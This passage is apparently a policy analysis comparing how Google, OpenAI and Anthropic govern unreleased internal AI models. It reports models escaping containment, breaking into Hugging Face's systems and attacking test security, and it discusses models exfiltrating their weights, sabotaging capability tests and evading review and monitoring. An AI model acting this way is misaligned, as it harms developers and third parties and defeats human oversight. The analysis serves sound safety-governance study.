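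A model that got its weights out would also need somewhere to run them. Large models require expensive chips, which a human thief could arrange in advance but a model would have to rent or take over. OpenAI sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers, and its examples for the highest tier include a model acquiring resources while people try to stop it. A less capable model might copy its weights but be unable to use them, although a person who found the copy could.

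Protection against theft also reduces the risk from models that act against their developers' intentions. Google points out that whoever steals a highly capable model may run it without adequate control or oversight. For example, a thief might give full internet access to a model that its developer had carefully restricted.

When an early version of Mythos Preview broke out of containment and reached the internet, it would still have had to get past weight security to copy itself, but it could already act outside the company.

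### The model causes harm while its weights stay put

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). 日本時事新聞 reports that a research model OpenAI did not plan to release was the main driver of the break-in. No one stole OpenAI's weights, so better protection against theft would not have prevented the harm to Hugging Face.

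Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the incident. This is the company's assessment of its own safeguards, but it suggests that the models its customers used were better protected than the ones its researchers used. It also shows a weakness in requiring safeguards only at release. The research model had no release date, so those safeguards might never have been required.

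OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not clearly fill this gap. It promised safeguards during development only for models at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI rated no model Critical until Astra, which was not involved in the incident. For a less capable research model, the clearest requirement before release was to secure its weights, and that applied only if the model had reached the High threshold.

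Two models with similar abilities may differ in how often they take unauthorised actions. After the July incident, OpenAI developed a test of whether a model given very hard hacking tasks would instead try to attack the security systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards on hacking, so the 56 percent figure does not describe normal use.

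Astra's result is encouraging because Astra is also much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a more capable model is not always more likely to break rules. But the test covered one kind of opportunity to break rules, and Astra may behave differently in situations unlike the test. Anthropic warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, which would make even a perfect score less reassuring.

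Staff may discover problems that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few employees access to a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed, so the company suspended access, made changes and restored limited access. OpenAI explains that persistence helps a model solve hard problems but also makes it more likely to do things nobody wants. It concludes that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do.

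Limited internal use can make a later release safer. However, some of the model's failures first happen during this use, on systems that matter to the company. Approval beforehand helps, but the company must also be able to stop the use if something goes wrong.

OpenAI had another incident after the one in July. On 20 September, after the company had tightened its requirements, a research model gained limited internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. This was much less serious than breaking into another company's systems, but OpenAI still stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. According to Axios, every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents by August.

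### The model corrupts the work it was asked to do

A model can also cause harm without breaking into anything. It might add a hidden flaw to code the company asks it to write, or report misleading results from an experiment it is asked to run. Because the model has permission to edit the files, a system that looks for unauthorised access would have nothing to detect.

Anthropic has a threshold for models that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can work towards goals on their own with some ability to conceal what they are doing. A person could deliberately direct a model towards such sabotage, or training could do so by accident.

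Anthropic thinks this danger currently applies most to models that AI companies use extensively in their own work. Such a model could influence how the company trains later models and the company's evidence about their safety. A flaw in training software could affect every later model the company makes with it, not just the people who use the software.

This kind of sabotage could also undermine the security duty. Suppose a company asks a model to write the test that decides whether its next model has reached a capability threshold. If the first model makes the test miss some dangerous abilities, the next model will appear to be below the threshold. The company would then leave the next model's weights under weaker security while believing it was following its framework.

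A model could also weaken security more directly. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A model with that job might leave a gap for a human thief in the system that protects the weights. The security of the weights would therefore depend partly on whether the company could trust the model's work.

Some ordinary security measures help, such as requiring a second person to approve any change to sensitive code, including changes a model makes. But review gives less protection as models improve. OpenAI's middle tier for loss of control includes models that can hide flaws well enough to survive expert review. At the highest tier, watching the model and reading its written reasoning could not reliably show whether it was evading human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and may change them substantially.

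The evidence for this danger is weaker than the evidence that models can break into other systems. The July incident was an intrusion and did not show that a model would secretly corrupt research. The concern comes mainly from what models may be able to do and how much work companies give them. Successful sabotage would be hard to notice, so a lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring.

### Google's review before high-risk internal use

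Google has the clearest written rule for deciding whether staff may use a model that could cause harm by itself. The rule covers "high-risk internal deployment", meaning employee use that could enable severe threats. Google's two examples are building internal security systems and automating AI research.

If a model has reached one of Google's thresholds for AI research, an internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable before such use begins. It bases this decision partly on a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. The supporting evidence may include tests of whether outside attackers or the model itself could get around the safeguards. The review therefore directly addresses dangers that remain even when the weights are secure.

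Google also requires a review at a lower threshold, which concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this threshold when it is good enough at finding and using details about its surroundings, and at avoiding basic oversight, that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then reassesses the risk periodically. It does not require a safety case at this level, and it may accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

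The main gap is that neither review is required for further development. Google defines internal deployment as releasing a model to employees for their use. Under that definition, a company could probably treat testing a research model as development, so a test like the one OpenAI was running in July might need no review. Google says it applies safeguards during training where appropriate, but its framework does not require them for training to continue.

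Google's lower AI-research threshold also leaves a gap, because a model reaches it only after it has sped up AI development. Google lists automating AI research as an example of high-risk internal use, so some of that use may have to happen before this threshold can trigger a review. The stealth threshold could trigger a review earlier, but only if Google has tested the model for stealth abilities.

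A model with strong hacking skills could also fall outside the rule, because Google's safeguards for its cyberattack threshold are not due until external deployment. Staff could use the model without this review unless it had also reached the stealth threshold or an AI-research threshold. A model capable of a serious break-in might well be able to evade basic oversight too, but Google would have to determine that separately.

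### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic relies more on explaining its decisions to the public. Its Risk Reports need to cover only the riskiest internal models, but they must always include those it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

If Anthropic determines between regular reports that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model within 30 days. Staff may have been using the model for some time before that determination. If they began on 1 March and Anthropic made the determination on 1 April, the analysis would be due by 1 May, two months after use began.

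The next Risk Report must explain how Anthropic decided to begin internal use and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Managers have a reason to think carefully because they will have to defend the decision later, but they don't have to convince anyone outside the company before internal use begins. Anthropic did more than its policy requires when it delayed internal use of Mythos Preview for a 24-hour review.

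For models that could carry out lasting sabotage, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that the models won't do so. It expects to be able to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it. At first, the argument might simply be that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic expects that companies will later need evidence about the model's tendencies and limits on what it can do inside the company.

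The standard of evidence rises again when models can automate AI research. By then, AI systems may have produced much of the research that a company uses to judge its own risks. Anthropic recommends that companies consider carefully whether the models could have manipulated this evidence. An outside reviewer would help, and Anthropic must hire at least one if a report covers such a model and omits so much that the public cannot assess its conclusions. But the reviewer might still have to rely on records that AI systems helped to produce.

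### OpenAI's separate expectations for each stage

Under its May 2026 legal framework, OpenAI applies its risk processes to some internal models, but only for risks that come from getting around oversight, and it does not explain which models qualify. If a covered model's remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve continued development and internal use. If the risk is too high, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model without further measures, but does not clearly promise to stop developing it.

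By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a much fuller system, with separate expectations for research, internal use and release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the review examines both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI may stop training or decide against release.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on restricting and monitoring the model, because it does not think training alone can yet make a model safe enough. It says it is especially strict at this stage because models have not finished their safety training, some experiments use far more agents than a public product would, and the agents take many actions that no person checks individually. This is a substantial change from older frameworks, which often treated research as the stage before the main safeguards were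 needed.

Once staff use the model for everyday work, it has wider access, and OpenAI relies more on its behavior. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend, before internal use could begin. This requirement can keep an unsafe model away from the company's systems. OpenAI lists it alongside encryption of the model's checkpoints, which protects the weights from theft.

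OpenAI now investigates safeguard failures even when they cause no harm, and any employee can propose publishing an account of the incident. If people at the company disagree about whether to publish, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This process could reveal problems before they become serious, though OpenAI still controls what outsiders learn.

OpenAI would ideally like the safety documentation it has proposed for major reinforcement learning runs to amount to full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power. It calls this an aspiration because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate. A binding rule of this kind would cover the development stage that Google's review leaves out.

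The table compares the rules for a model's own harmful actions, leaving aside the duty to protect its weights.

| Document | During training and testing | For internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Google's framework, April 2026 | No required risk review | Review before high-risk use, if the model has reached an AI-research or stealth threshold |
| OpenAI's legal framework, May 2026 | Approval to continue if the risk is acceptable, but unclear coverage of unreleased models | Covers some models, for risks from getting around oversight |
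| Anthropic's framework, July 2026 | No required review before training continues | Public analysis of the riskiest models, sometimes after use has begun |
| OpenAI's account of its practices, November 2026 | Restrictions and monitoring | Safety review before use begins |

### Is weight security still the main duty before release?

Google's framework sets two conditions for accepting a dangerous model's risk, and only weight security applies to further development. It is therefore still the main duty for models in training. Google could meet this condition and keep every copy of the weights safe, but still have an incident like the one in July.

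For internal use, the answer depends more on the company and the model. When staff want to do high-risk work with a model at an AI-research threshold, Google gives its risk review and weight security equal standing. Anthropic's promises about a model's own actions mostly require the company to assess the danger and publish its findings. Its promise to maintain ASL-3 protections is firmer, so security remains the stronger duty in its framework.

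After the July incident and its pause of some work on Astra, OpenAI put much of its effort into controlling what its models could do during research, and it has gone further in practice than other developers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now applies stronger safeguards to training and testing as well as release. Weight security is probably now one of OpenAI's several duties before release, rather than the main one.

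These newer expectations are less settled than the duty to secure weights. OpenAI has published a description of its practices, but it was still preparing the framework that would turn its training guidelines into requirements. It has also named its May document as its framework under California law, and that document covers internal models much more narrowly. OpenAI could therefore change some of its November practices without breaking a promise in either of its formal frameworks.

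Governments are starting to pay more attention to this stage. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute said that AI progress had outpaced several existing safety practices and that risks now appear earlier, during development. The institute wants to work with companies on technical practices that could later inform formal standards. It is not seeking to impose requirements, so for now companies will largely decide how much to restrict their unreleased models.
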